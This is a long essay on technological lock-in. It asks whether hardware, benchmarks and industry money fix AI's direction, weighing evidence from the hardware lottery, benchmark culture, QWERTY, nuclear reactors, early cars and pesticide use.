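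| Benefit to people in the data | 0 | 40 |
| Net gain for everyone | 20 | 20 |

Society gains 20 per company in both columns, but in the second an organiser has no profit to share, because the companies would have to be paid to switch. The people in the data could in principle pay them, but someone would have to organise those people, and there may be millions of them. Pollution presents the same problem. World Commerce Review's *The role of competition in the transition to climate neutrality* explains that companies tend to pollute too much when they do not bear the full cost to society.

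The sceptics' view therefore leads to the fairly precise prediction that a property such as interpretability or privacy will spread only if it doesn't reduce performance, if its benefits make up for the loss, or if the law requires it. Those benefits might be that customers will pay more for the property or that it helps engineers find expensive mistakes. To test the prediction, researchers have to measure the loss in performance separately from which method wins. Otherwise a sceptic can call any winning method the most competitive one, and no evidence could count against the view.

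Research funding still has a role if the prediction is right. In the second column, a research programme that cut the cost of switching from 30 to 8 would make switching profitable, even though companies receive only a fifth of the benefit. The improvement would last after the grants ended because the cost would stay low. But a head start that didn't reduce most of the cost would have no lasting effect.

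### Unleaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol is a good precedent from the history of pollution control. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Preventing knock without lead required more refining or other additives, and a driver who paid extra for unleaded petrol got only a tiny share of the benefit of cleaner air.

American law changed this in stages. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on exhaust fumes, and carmakers responded by fitting catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. Regulators then required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Without that rule, stations would have had little reason to stock unleaded petrol while few cars needed it, and drivers would have avoided cars that were hard to refuel. Even so, some drivers put leaded petrol into cars designed for unleaded because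 it was cheaper. Regulators kept reducing the lead allowed in petrol, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s, cut back the work around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production, and later amendments required a phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch.

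Both changes relied on law because the public shared the benefit, while any company that acted alone would have borne the cost and risked losing business to rivals. Research was still necessary, since governments could phase out CFCs more easily once substitutes were available. But DuPont's decisions suggest that the prospect of regulation strongly influenced whether a company paid for that research. Once they had to stop using CFCs, some electronics manufacturers found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards.

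A sceptic can reply that neither case involved a fundamentally different design. Cars still burned petrol, and most refrigerators still worked by compressing and evaporating a fluid. The precedents therefore make a stronger case for requiring private training of existing architectures than for replacing those architectures with readable models. The rules also have to cover the right property. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut those too.

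Enforcement would probably be harder in AI. An inspector can test a sample of petrol for lead, but usually cannot tell from a model's answers whether its developer used differential privacy or how strict a privacy limit they set, so the regulator would need access to the code and training records. Governments gave up little military advantage when they agreed to phase out CFCs, but they may be much less willing to accept restrictions that weaken AI systems their armed forces want to use.

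## The case that hardware, benchmarks and company money decide

Some people accept that machine learning is path dependent but think the chips on sale, the benchmarks researchers compete on and the spending of a few large companies do more than research grants to determine which technique wins. Almost nobody chose those things with interpretability or privacy in mind, so a funder could back a good method early and still see it lose for reasons unrelated to its quality.

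### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network, a model that passes data through many layers of simple calculations. By her dating, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training these networks, in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which suit images, date from 1982, but the field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until three decades later.

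Ordinary processors were too slow to train neural networks with many layers in a reasonable time. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and many of these multiplications can run at the same time. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence and fetches data from memory through a single channel, which became a bottleneck.

Some people did try to build specialised machines, but general-purpose chips were improving so quickly that a specialised design could be out of date soon after it appeared. The Connection Machine of 1985 could do many calculations at once, but its designers intended it for logic programming, and the manufacturer went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out. A few groups made chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but they had no consumer market to pay for the next version.

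Video games provided that market. Manufacturers had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which also involves many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

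Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP or Prolog, two languages that suit logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people working on them used low-level code. Convenient tools became common only in the 2000s.

Hooker thinks the same thing may be happening to ideas that today's chips run badly. She cites a 2019 paper on capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very slowly on GPUs and other chips optimised for matrix multiplication.

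The choice of chip can determine which of two methods is faster. Suppose method X needs only a quarter as many calculations as method Y, but a chip reaches 50% of its top speed on Y and 5% on X. X then takes two and a half times as long as Y. On a chip that ran both at 50%, X would take a quarter as long as Y.

Somebody could build that chip, but according to Hooker a new generation costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. If a $60 million chip cut the computing bill by three-quarters, it would pay for itself once it had replaced $80 million worth of computing. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing would reach that point in about a month, while a university group with a $1 million grant never would. Even the company would have to believe in X before building the chip. Hooker reports that a chip makes economic sense only if its use lasts more than three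 years, so designers concentrate on models that already have customers.

### The reply that deep learning won on merit

In a post for Computer Architecture Today, the Google DeepMind researchers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg set out the obvious objection that luck had little to do with deep learning's dominance. Deep learning dominates because it turns extra computing power into better results, as Sutton said winning methods do. If everyone builds for the same kind of chip, ideas also compete on more equal terms, and each improvement to the chip helps the whole field.

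They answer that the terms are equal only for ideas that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Little software supports other kinds of chip because hardly anyone uses them, and the lack of software keeps people from starting. They want to make the current chips, which made deep learning possible, more flexible rather than abandon them. The GPU succeeded in AI because its makers had made a graphics chip general enough for other work.

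Both sides agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened with different chips, which Hooker concedes is hard to model. Her main example, neural networks, supports a weaker conclusion than permanent lock-in, because they had the wrong hardware for decades but succeeded once suitable chips became cheap. In Page's terms, hardware clearly affected outcomes for a long time but may not have affected the long-run equilibrium.

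That delay still matters to a funder. A grant in 1990 could have kept research on neural networks going, as Canadian funding later did, but it probably could not have made them the standard before cheap parallel chips existed.

### Switching costs and an arbitrary path

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, extend the argument beyond chips. They wrote as transformers were spreading from translation to images, speech and protein structure. A transformer is a neural network built around attention, a calculation of how much each part of the input should influence every other part. They see research narrowing in two waves, first around 2015, when neural networks pushed other kinds of machine learning to the margins, and again when transformers began to displace other kinds of neural network.

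They claim first that the software and skills built up around neural networks make them very hard to abandon. Someone building a rival from a different branch of statistics starts without that software or those skills, and can expect less interest in the results. Each year of work on neural networks also makes further work on them easier relative to exploring something else.

Fishman and Hancox-Li's second claim is that the field's path has been largely arbitrary. Some of their evidence comes from metric learning, in which a system learns to place similar items close together so that it can, for example, match two photographs of the same bird. Researchers had reported progress for about a decade, but a study they cite found that very little of it remained after accounting for increased computing power. People who proposed new methods had larger computing budgets than their predecessors, and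 little incentive to tune the older methods as carefully as their own.

Suppose an old method scored 70 and a new one scores 80 with much more computing. If the old method would score 79 with the same computing, only one of the ten points comes from the new idea, but someone reading the two papers would credit the idea with all ten.

Their other evidence comes from image classification. By 2022 transformers held the top five places on the ImageNet benchmark. Some of that success came from engineering improvements that also work in other neural networks. When researchers added several of these to an older convolutional network, it became competitive with transformers on large image datasets.

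These results are better evidence that the field misjudges why methods win than that it is locked in. Both compare neural networks with each other, and the second suggests that engineers can move improvements from one architecture to another fairly easily. The high switching costs apply mainly to leaving neural networks altogether. For that case, Fishman and Hancox-Li offer a plausible mechanism but no measurement. They accept that researchers can find out whether another approach would do better only by investing similar time and effort in it.

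The image result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to steer the field. If two architectures perform about equally well, adopters have little reason to resist a push towards either. If one were also easier to interpret, the field could choose it with almost no loss in performance.

### What benchmarks reward

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a prediction task, a standard dataset split into training and test portions, a measure of success and a public ranking. The measure is usually accuracy, so a medical model that a doctor can follow, scoring 94.8%, would rank below an opaque one scoring 95%.

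Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how accuracy became so important. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues to estimate how quickly researchers published on five families of methods.

Until the 1980s, DARPA gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions, and rival schools of AI had no agreed way to settle their disputes. After many promised results failed to appear, funding collapsed. DARPA then began running competitions, starting with speech recognition. The team with the highest accuracy on unseen data won the grant, and all teams had to share their methods.

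For about 25 years these competitions produced no dominant technique. Decision trees and other readable models were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, followed by support vector machines and then certain Bayesian models. Koch and Peterson argue that this was because data and computing power were scarce enough that the different kinds of model were about equally accurate, and because reviewers and theorists still cared about qualities besides accuracy. For example, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed less data got credit for it. Tables showing only accuracy have since largely replaced those plots.

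The balance ended after AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but GPUs let its makers use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Publications on neural networks surged from 2013, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also dates the new era from that year. Koch and Peterson find that the number of publications on the other families stayed roughly level, so those families' share of a fast-growing field shrank.

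Benchmarks helped keep it that way. If a paper needs a record score to be noticed, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes this as a feedback loop in which benchmarks and particular types of model reinforce each other. Luck can also affect the scores. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that a method's rank often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method itself.

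But benchmarks also helped neural networks overcome years of prejudice. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without ImageNet and similar tests, the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, or might not have accepted them yet. A benchmark makes it easy to switch to a method that scores better on the chosen measure, but gives people no reason to switch to one that is better in other ways.

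Standards of evidence also vary between fields. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that, since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers, while the number using logistic and linear regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than total output. Logistic regression, which is fairly easy to interpret, is still well established in medicine, where researchers validate their results differently from computer scientists.

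Koch and Peterson's history is evidence that public money can steer AI. DARPA started its competitions with a small budget and changed how the whole field measured progress. It had more influence when it paid for results on a chosen test than when it funded leading researchers and let them set the agenda. A funder who wants interpretable or private methods might therefore get more from a widely used benchmark that scores those properties than from grants for individual projects.

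### Whether AI research has become narrower

If the field is locking itself in, the range of its research should shrink. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in arXiv, an online archive of papers, often posted before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million articles dating up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were too common or vague to be useful.

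They measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so ten equal topics give 0.1. If one topic has 55% of the papers and nine have 5% each, the total is about 0.33, which means that research is more concentrated.
- **The Rao-Stirling index** also takes account of how different the topics are, so an even split between two similar topics counts for less than one between two unrelated topics.
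- **The Weitzman measure** adds up the differences between topics and ignores their size. A neglected topic still counts in full as long as someone works on it.

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on the first two measures, then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues found the same general pattern when they used a different method of finding AI papers, a different topic algorithm and equal numbers of papers from each year.

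Klinger and colleagues then compared papers that had a company author with papers that had none, using repeated random samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and did less work on health or on the legal and ethical effects of AI. When they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, the difference was less clear, and many estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. Some of the organisations with the narrowest research were elite American universities, including MIT and Stanford.

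Company papers also received more citations, with an average of 26 against 14 for other papers. They still received roughly twice as many after adjustment for year, topic and the size of the collaboration.

This is only modest evidence of lock-in. The study covers topics, and the spread of one technique can increase the number of topics. Diversity rose fastest while neural networks were taking over, probably in part because people were trying them on so many new problems. Klinger and colleagues also say their analysis is descriptive and cannot show that companies caused the levelling off. Their data end before chatbots became popular, so the findings are of limited use for understanding the field today.

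### Industry's share of the field

The figures for money, people and computing power are more one-sided. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* collects several of them.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired by industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
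| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of 20 benchmarks led by industry, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

Companies produce a much larger share of the largest models than of papers. Universities can still publish ideas, but they can seldom test them at full scale. On ImageNet in 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Canada's national computing service could meet only about 20% of academic demand for GPUs in recent years, according to Brookings.

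Public budgets for AI are small compared with company spending. Brookings puts AI spending by US federal agencies at $1.5 billion in 2021, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone two years earlier. Koch and Peterson give a larger public figure of more than $6 billion in 2022, presumably because they count more programmes, and compare it with at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

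Klinger and colleagues conclude that research funding aimed at changing AI's direction is unlikely to have much effect unless governments also change what companies want to develop. They suggest penalties for algorithmic failures or for heavy use of personal data. But companies' large share of total spending doesn't give them control over every choice. They use published research because it saves them work, so a small grant can influence how they spend much larger budgets if it produces something they want.

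### How fast the field has switched

Machine learning researchers have made several large changes to their tools and architectures within a few years, which suggests that switching costs are not very high everywhere in the field.

Before transformers, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A Google team published the transformer in 2017. In 2022, Fishman and Hancox-Li reported that transformers led the rankings for most language tasks and had overtaken convolutional networks on images. Researchers' years of experience with recurrent networks did little to keep those networks in use.

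But transformers had an advantage on existing chips. During training, a transformer can process all the words in a passage at once, which makes fuller use of a GPU, while a recurrent network has to finish one step before starting the next. Koch and Peterson note that transformers are harder to explain than the networks they replaced. Researchers accepted that loss in return for better performance.

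Researchers switched their main software library just as quickly. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch 14 months later. Early versions of TensorFlow required users to define a whole calculation before running any of it, whereas PyTorch ran each line immediately, which made mistakes easier to find. By 2019, more papers at several leading conferences used PyTorch than TensorFlow. Google's head start and resources did not keep TensorFlow ahead in research, although companies that had built products on it switched more slowly.

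A third change, the partial replacement of attention with state-space layers, is still under way. Because attention compares every word with every other, a text 100 times longer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does, so the longer text needs only 100 times as much work. The summary can lose details, so developers often combine state-space layers with attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, include hybrids with nine state-space layers for each attention layer. Nvidia began releasing its hybrid Nemotron 3 models that December, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses a related mixture.

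The Chinese company MiniMax used a less compute-intensive form of attention in most layers of its M1 model in June 2025, but returned to full attention for M2 a few months later. It said that the less intensive forms still did worse on complex reasoning and had less mature software. The leading American laboratories publish little about their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how far hybrid designs have spread among the most capable models.

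Two academics, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, developed Mamba, the best-known state-space design for language. Large companies adopted it because it reduced their costs. University researchers can therefore change what companies build, at least when the change saves money.

### Strong lock-in in chips, weak lock-in above them

Each of these switches left something underneath unchanged.

| Switch | What changed | What stayed |
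|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | The architecture | Backpropagation, GPUs |
| TensorFlow to PyTorch | The software library | The architectures, GPUs |
| Transformers to hybrids | Most of the attention layers | Some attention, PyTorch, GPUs |

This pattern suggests that lock-in is strong in chips and weaker in the software and architectures that run on them. The first version of the Mamba architecture, for example, made limited use of the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. In 2024 Dao and Gu published a second version that did more of its work as matrix multiplication and trained considerably faster. They adapted the method to the chip because they could do that in a research paper, whereas they had no way to change the chip.

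AI is locked in to one type of calculation, matrix multiplication, more than to one manufacturer. Google trains its models on its own chips, and other companies sell alternatives to Nvidia's, but all are built to multiply matrices. Hooker calls matrix multiplication a safe target for designers because so many products already depend on it. Chips change when enough customers want the same change. By 2020, for example, some could skip part of the work in networks where many values are zero.

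Physical cost is not the whole explanation, though. Backpropagation is mathematics, so a researcher can stop using it without buying anything, yet it has outlasted several generations of chips. Koch and Peterson quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared a 1989 network with those of 2022 and found that the basic recipe had hardly changed. Backpropagation may last because it still works best. But libraries, architectures and chips are also designed for it, and that kind of dependence can make a technique harder to replace than an expensive machine.

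Every switch in the table, like the rapid spread of reasoning models, offered better performance, lower costs or easier work, so none shows how researchers would treat a method that was more private or easier to understand but less accurate. The record does suggest that such a method would face the lowest barriers if it worked with backpropagation and matrix multiplication, because it could then spread through a software update, as PyTorch and the hybrids did. One that needed a new kind of chip would need a much richer sponsor. Hooker notes that DARPA had committed $1.5 billion to microelectronics research and China $47 billion to semiconductors, and she thinks even sums like these may be far too small, because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

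## Have inferior technologies been locked in? Evidence from outside AI

Much of the dispute over lock-in concerns older technologies, because machine learning is too young to show whether a field would stay with a worse technique for generations. A convincing case of lock-in needs a rival that people could have chosen, an early event that tipped the choice, and good reason to think the rival was better. The last is the hardest to show, because people have usually spent far more money and effort improving the winner.

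### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the type hit the paper from below and jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession. Typists could not see the text as it was printed, so a jam could fill a line with one repeated letter before they noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce jams, and mechanics at the gun maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

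QWERTY's market position was weak at first. Remington launched a $125 machine during a depression, and Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors had already found ways to avoid jams, for example by putting the type on a rotating sleeve. Some of their machines came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

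David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its developers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. This gave offices a reason to buy the machine that trained typists could use, and typists a reason to learn the keyboard that most offices owned. Few employers would pay to retrain staff who could take the skill to another firm. Manufacturers gave way because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, even though their machines had never needed it.

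The history of the QWERTY keyboard layout is good evidence of path dependence. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) checked popular stories about the layout with probability calculations and simple search experiments, and concluded that particular historical circumstances strongly influenced its development. But David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system". That claim requires evidence that another layout was better.

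A layout designed to prevent jams need not be slow. A commenter on the online review *How bad is QWERTY really* points out that the best way to stop neighbouring typebars colliding is to make the typist's hands alternate, which also helps on a modern keyboard. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, regard QWERTY as an efficient design and think David's article helped establish misconceptions about it.

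### What the typing trials measured

David's main evidence was about the Dvorak keyboard, a later layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gain from switching to Dvorak supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. The Navy's 1944 report covered two small groups of typists. Fourteen retrained on Dvorak, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute (75%). Eighteen others had extra training on QWERTY and went from 29 to 37 (28%). However, the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but averaged several tests at each end for the QWERTY group. When typists are improving steadily, averaging raises their starting score and lowers their final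 one, so this method understated the QWERTY group's progress. It is also unclear how the Navy chose the QWERTY group. Dvorak himself was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis suspect that he was involved in the trial.

They give more weight to a 1956 trial that Earle Strong ran for the US General Services Administration. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to recover their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias and complained that he did not keep his raw data. With only ten people in each group, he could also have missed a small difference.

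Later estimates by ergonomists mostly give Dvorak an advantage of a few per cent. If the true figure is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist has to type for 2,000 hours to recover the lost time, or about four years at two hours each working day. With a gain of 40%, the top of the range in the Apple advertising that David quotes, it would take 250 hours, or about six months. Whether a trained typist should switch therefore depends mainly on the size of the gain, which nobody has measured well.

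Dvorak's layout also did not exist in the 1890s, so the trials cannot show that the market chose badly at the time. The rival that lost then was the Ideal keyboard. The trials are better evidence about whether people would later leave QWERTY for something superior. Switching is now easier for beginners, who have no old habits to lose and can select Dvorak in a computer's settings for free. David doubted in 1985 that people would often use the Dvorak switch Apple had built in, and few people have. Schools and shared computers still give people a reason to use QWERTY, but the simplest explanation is that the gain from switching is too small for most people to care about. The keyboard shows that a small lead can last for more than a century, but there is little sign that this one has harmed users much.

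### Escaping an inferior platform in the laboratory

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used a laboratory experiment to avoid the argument over which product was better. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY* (2009), they explain that researchers in a laboratory can clearly define the inferior platform, control its head start, and repeat the contest.

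HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, describes an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which 80 participants played in groups of four. Each contest lasted 15 rounds, and for the first five only one platform was open, usually the inferior one. In all 60 contests, the group ended up on the better platform. When the better platform arrived later and cost more to join, its share grew more slowly but still reached 90% after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that theorists had exaggerated the danger of lock-in.

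In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with students at a Norwegian business school and got nearly the same result. They then changed one payoff. Each group had two players of each of two types, which we can think of as buyers and sellers. A seller did best on a platform with many buyers and no other seller. The table gives one player's payoffs in one version of the game, after the joining fee.

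| A player's situation | On the better platform | On the worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| All four players are there | 9 | 7 |
| The player is there alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both players of the other type are there, and the rival of the same type is not | 10 | 8, raised to 19 |

Everyone still does best if all four choose the better platform, and anyone who leaves it on their own still drops from 9 to 1. By ordinary economic reasoning, raising the 8 to 19 should have made no difference. But when the worse platform had the head start in this version, the better one attracted less than 30% of choices during the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland explain this by a simple form of learning, in which people repeat choices that earned them a lot. A player who had once earned a large reward on the worse platform tended to go back to it.

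The worse platform's head start also mattered. In their statistical analysis, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had opened first, and 9 points less likely under the original payoffs, although the second estimate was less certain. Even so, the groups did not settle on the worse platform. In the last set of rounds, players in the altered game changed their choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% in the original. Heggedal and Helland call this a failure to coordinate, not an outcome like QWERTY.

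These experiments support Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that people who know which option is better can often move to it together. But the participants could read the payoffs from a table, had no skills or equipment to lose by switching, and chose between platforms that did not improve with use. The experiments therefore leave out learning and durable investments, which are central to David's explanation of keyboard lock-in.

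### Submarines and civil nuclear power

Nuclear power has all the features that were missing in the laboratory. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Its main rivals in the 1950s used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas.

The US Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines and naval engineers already had experience with water under pressure. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, also tried liquid sodium as a coolant. Sodium reacts violently with water, and after leaks in the *Seawolf*, the Navy replaced the submarine's reactor with a light-water one. The light-water *Nautilus* had already been at sea since 1955.

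When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover. His team adapted a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier, and the plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Cowan argues that light-water reactors had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and that by the time other designs were ready, they were too well established to displace.

Other decisions then extended the lead. In 1958 the United States offered European countries loans and enriched uranium for American reactors. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete power stations at fixed prices, and lost a lot of money when construction cost more than they had expected. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a superior technology to do this kind of early spending, but a company can also do it simply because the technology is the one it knows how to build.

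Public support for power reactors was far larger than a normal research grant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission's research took about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors averaged around 40% of the Commission's research. If that share was steady, they took about 8% of all federal research spending at first and 4% later. The federal research budget has recently been roughly $200 billion a year, so 8% would be $16 billion, more than ten times Brookings's figure for federal AI spending in 2021.

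The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy study describes the value of this protection as highly uncertain, but estimates that it was at least as much as the Commission spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The limit gave companies less reason to look for a safer design.

In 1954 the Commission began a five-year programme covering five types of reactor, including sodium-cooled and fast breeder designs as well as light water. The other types received research funding, but none had a customer like the Navy, which went on to order dozens of light water reactors. This suggests that operating experience and repeat orders did more than research funding to make light water the standard.

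The evidence that a better design lost is weaker. Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior", which is a judgement about what reactors might have become with equal development. Canada's heavy-water reactors support that judgement to some extent, since they can run on unenriched uranium, can refuel without shutting down, and had some of the world's best operating records in the early 1980s. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors are evidence against it, since construction of the one at Dungeness began in 1965 and it did not supply electricity until 1983. Nobody has built the rival designs in comparable numbers, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to design and how much to experience.

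Most countries that changed reactor design moved towards light water, the leading design. France gave up its gas-graphite design for light water in 1969, and Britain built a light-water plant that opened in 1995, while Canada kept heavy water and the industry it had built around it. Increasing returns would have drawn countries to light water even if another design had more potential, but countries might also have chosen it because it was better. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence, nuclear power is a clear case of persistence, but nobody has shown that the United States made an avoidable mistake.

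### Electric and petrol cars

Petrol, electric and steam cars were about equal in the United States in 1900, but petrol dominated a decade later. To estimate what influenced manufacturers' choice of technology, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, built a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models, with locations as detailed as the municipality. Their published dataset dates the models to between 1895 and 1942. They found that the slow spread of electricity supply was a key factor in petrol's success.

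They then used the model to estimate what would have happened if electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. They calculate that the balance would have tipped towards electric cars, most of all in large cities.

Like Taalbi and Nielsen, Page attributes petrol's success largely to infrastructure. He thinks petrol would nearly always win, but he takes the state of the electricity supply as given. When Taalbi and Nielsen allow the grid to develop sooner, electric cars win instead.

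The study is therefore only moderate evidence for the kind of path dependence in Arthur's model, where a few chance adoptions can decide the outcome. Building a national grid 15 years earlier would have been an enormous undertaking. It would also have created conditions very different from those manufacturers actually faced, and a statistical model is less reliable further from the conditions in its data. But the study is a good reason to doubt that petrol won purely because of the quality of the cars.

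It is also unclear whether electric cars were better for buyers in 1910. They were quiet and easy to start, but petrol cars could travel further and refuel quickly. From 1912, electric starters replaced the hand crank, removing one of the petrol car's main disadvantages. The clearest advantage of electric cars was cleaner air, which mostly benefited people other than the driver.

A century later some countries did move away from petrol cars, and Norway went furthest. In 2024 nearly nine in ten new cars there were fully electric. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk, 2021) tracks sales and charging stations in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, with particular attention to places that previously had no charging station. According to MIT CEEPR's summary, the first installations had a lasting and growing effect on electric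 car adoption, and extra chargers mattered less as the network grew. Opening more stations also increased adoption more than adding charging points at fewer stations, because drivers worried about running out of power.

Charging stations alone were not enough. Norway had exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes, and manufacturers could use lithium-ion batteries, which other companies had improved for phones and laptops. Hana Nielsen, quoted in Anthropocene Magazine's *Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road* (2021), warns against stop-and-go policies, which make buyers and manufacturers afraid to invest in a technology that might fail. Escaping the lock-in was possible once electric cars had become much better, but it took about a hundred years and a lot of public help.

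### Chemical spraying and integrated pest control

Of the four cases, pest control most resembles that of a privacy-preserving method, because the less harmful approach lost ground and much of the harm fell on outsiders. Before the Second World War, farmers already used poisons such as arsenic, but they also rotated crops and relied on insects that eat pests. In the late 1880s, for example, an imported Australian ladybird saved California's orange groves from a sap-sucking insect.

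In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller found that DDT killed insects. Allied armies used it against typhus and malaria during the war, and manufacturers who had expanded production to supply them began selling it to American farmers in 1945. It was cheap and killed so many kinds of insects that farmers hardly needed to identify the pest.

In *Sprayed to Death*, Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby (1996) compared chemical spraying with integrated pest management. A farmer using the integrated approach counts the pests in a field and sprays only when they are likely to cause more damage than the treatment would cost. Otherwise, the farmer relies on natural predators, resistant plants and the timing of planting. Cowan and Gunby argue that path dependence helps explain why most farmers kept spraying despite evidence that the integrated approach could be at least as profitable.

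One reason is that broad insecticides also kill the predators that eat the pests, so a farmer who stops spraying may lose much of the crop before the predators return. Suppose spraying earns a farm 100 a year, and integrated control earns 60 in its first year, 80 in its second and 110 a year after that. A farmer who switches loses 60 over the first two years and needs six more years to recover it. A farmer with a five-year lease would therefore earn more by continuing to spray, even though integrated control is better in the long run.

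Farmers also depend on their neighbours, because insecticide can drift over a boundary and kill predators on a farm that has stopped using it. If this happened every other year in the example, the farm might never reach 110. A farmer whose neighbours spray could therefore lose money by switching, even though all of them might gain if they switched together.

Knowledge also accumulated unevenly. A chemical company can recover the cost of research and sales advice by selling insecticide. Hardly anyone can recover those costs by selling advice to count insects and wait, so research on integrated methods depended more on universities and governments. Farmers using these methods also had to learn which predators and pests lived in their area, whereas the instructions for insecticide were much the same everywhere.

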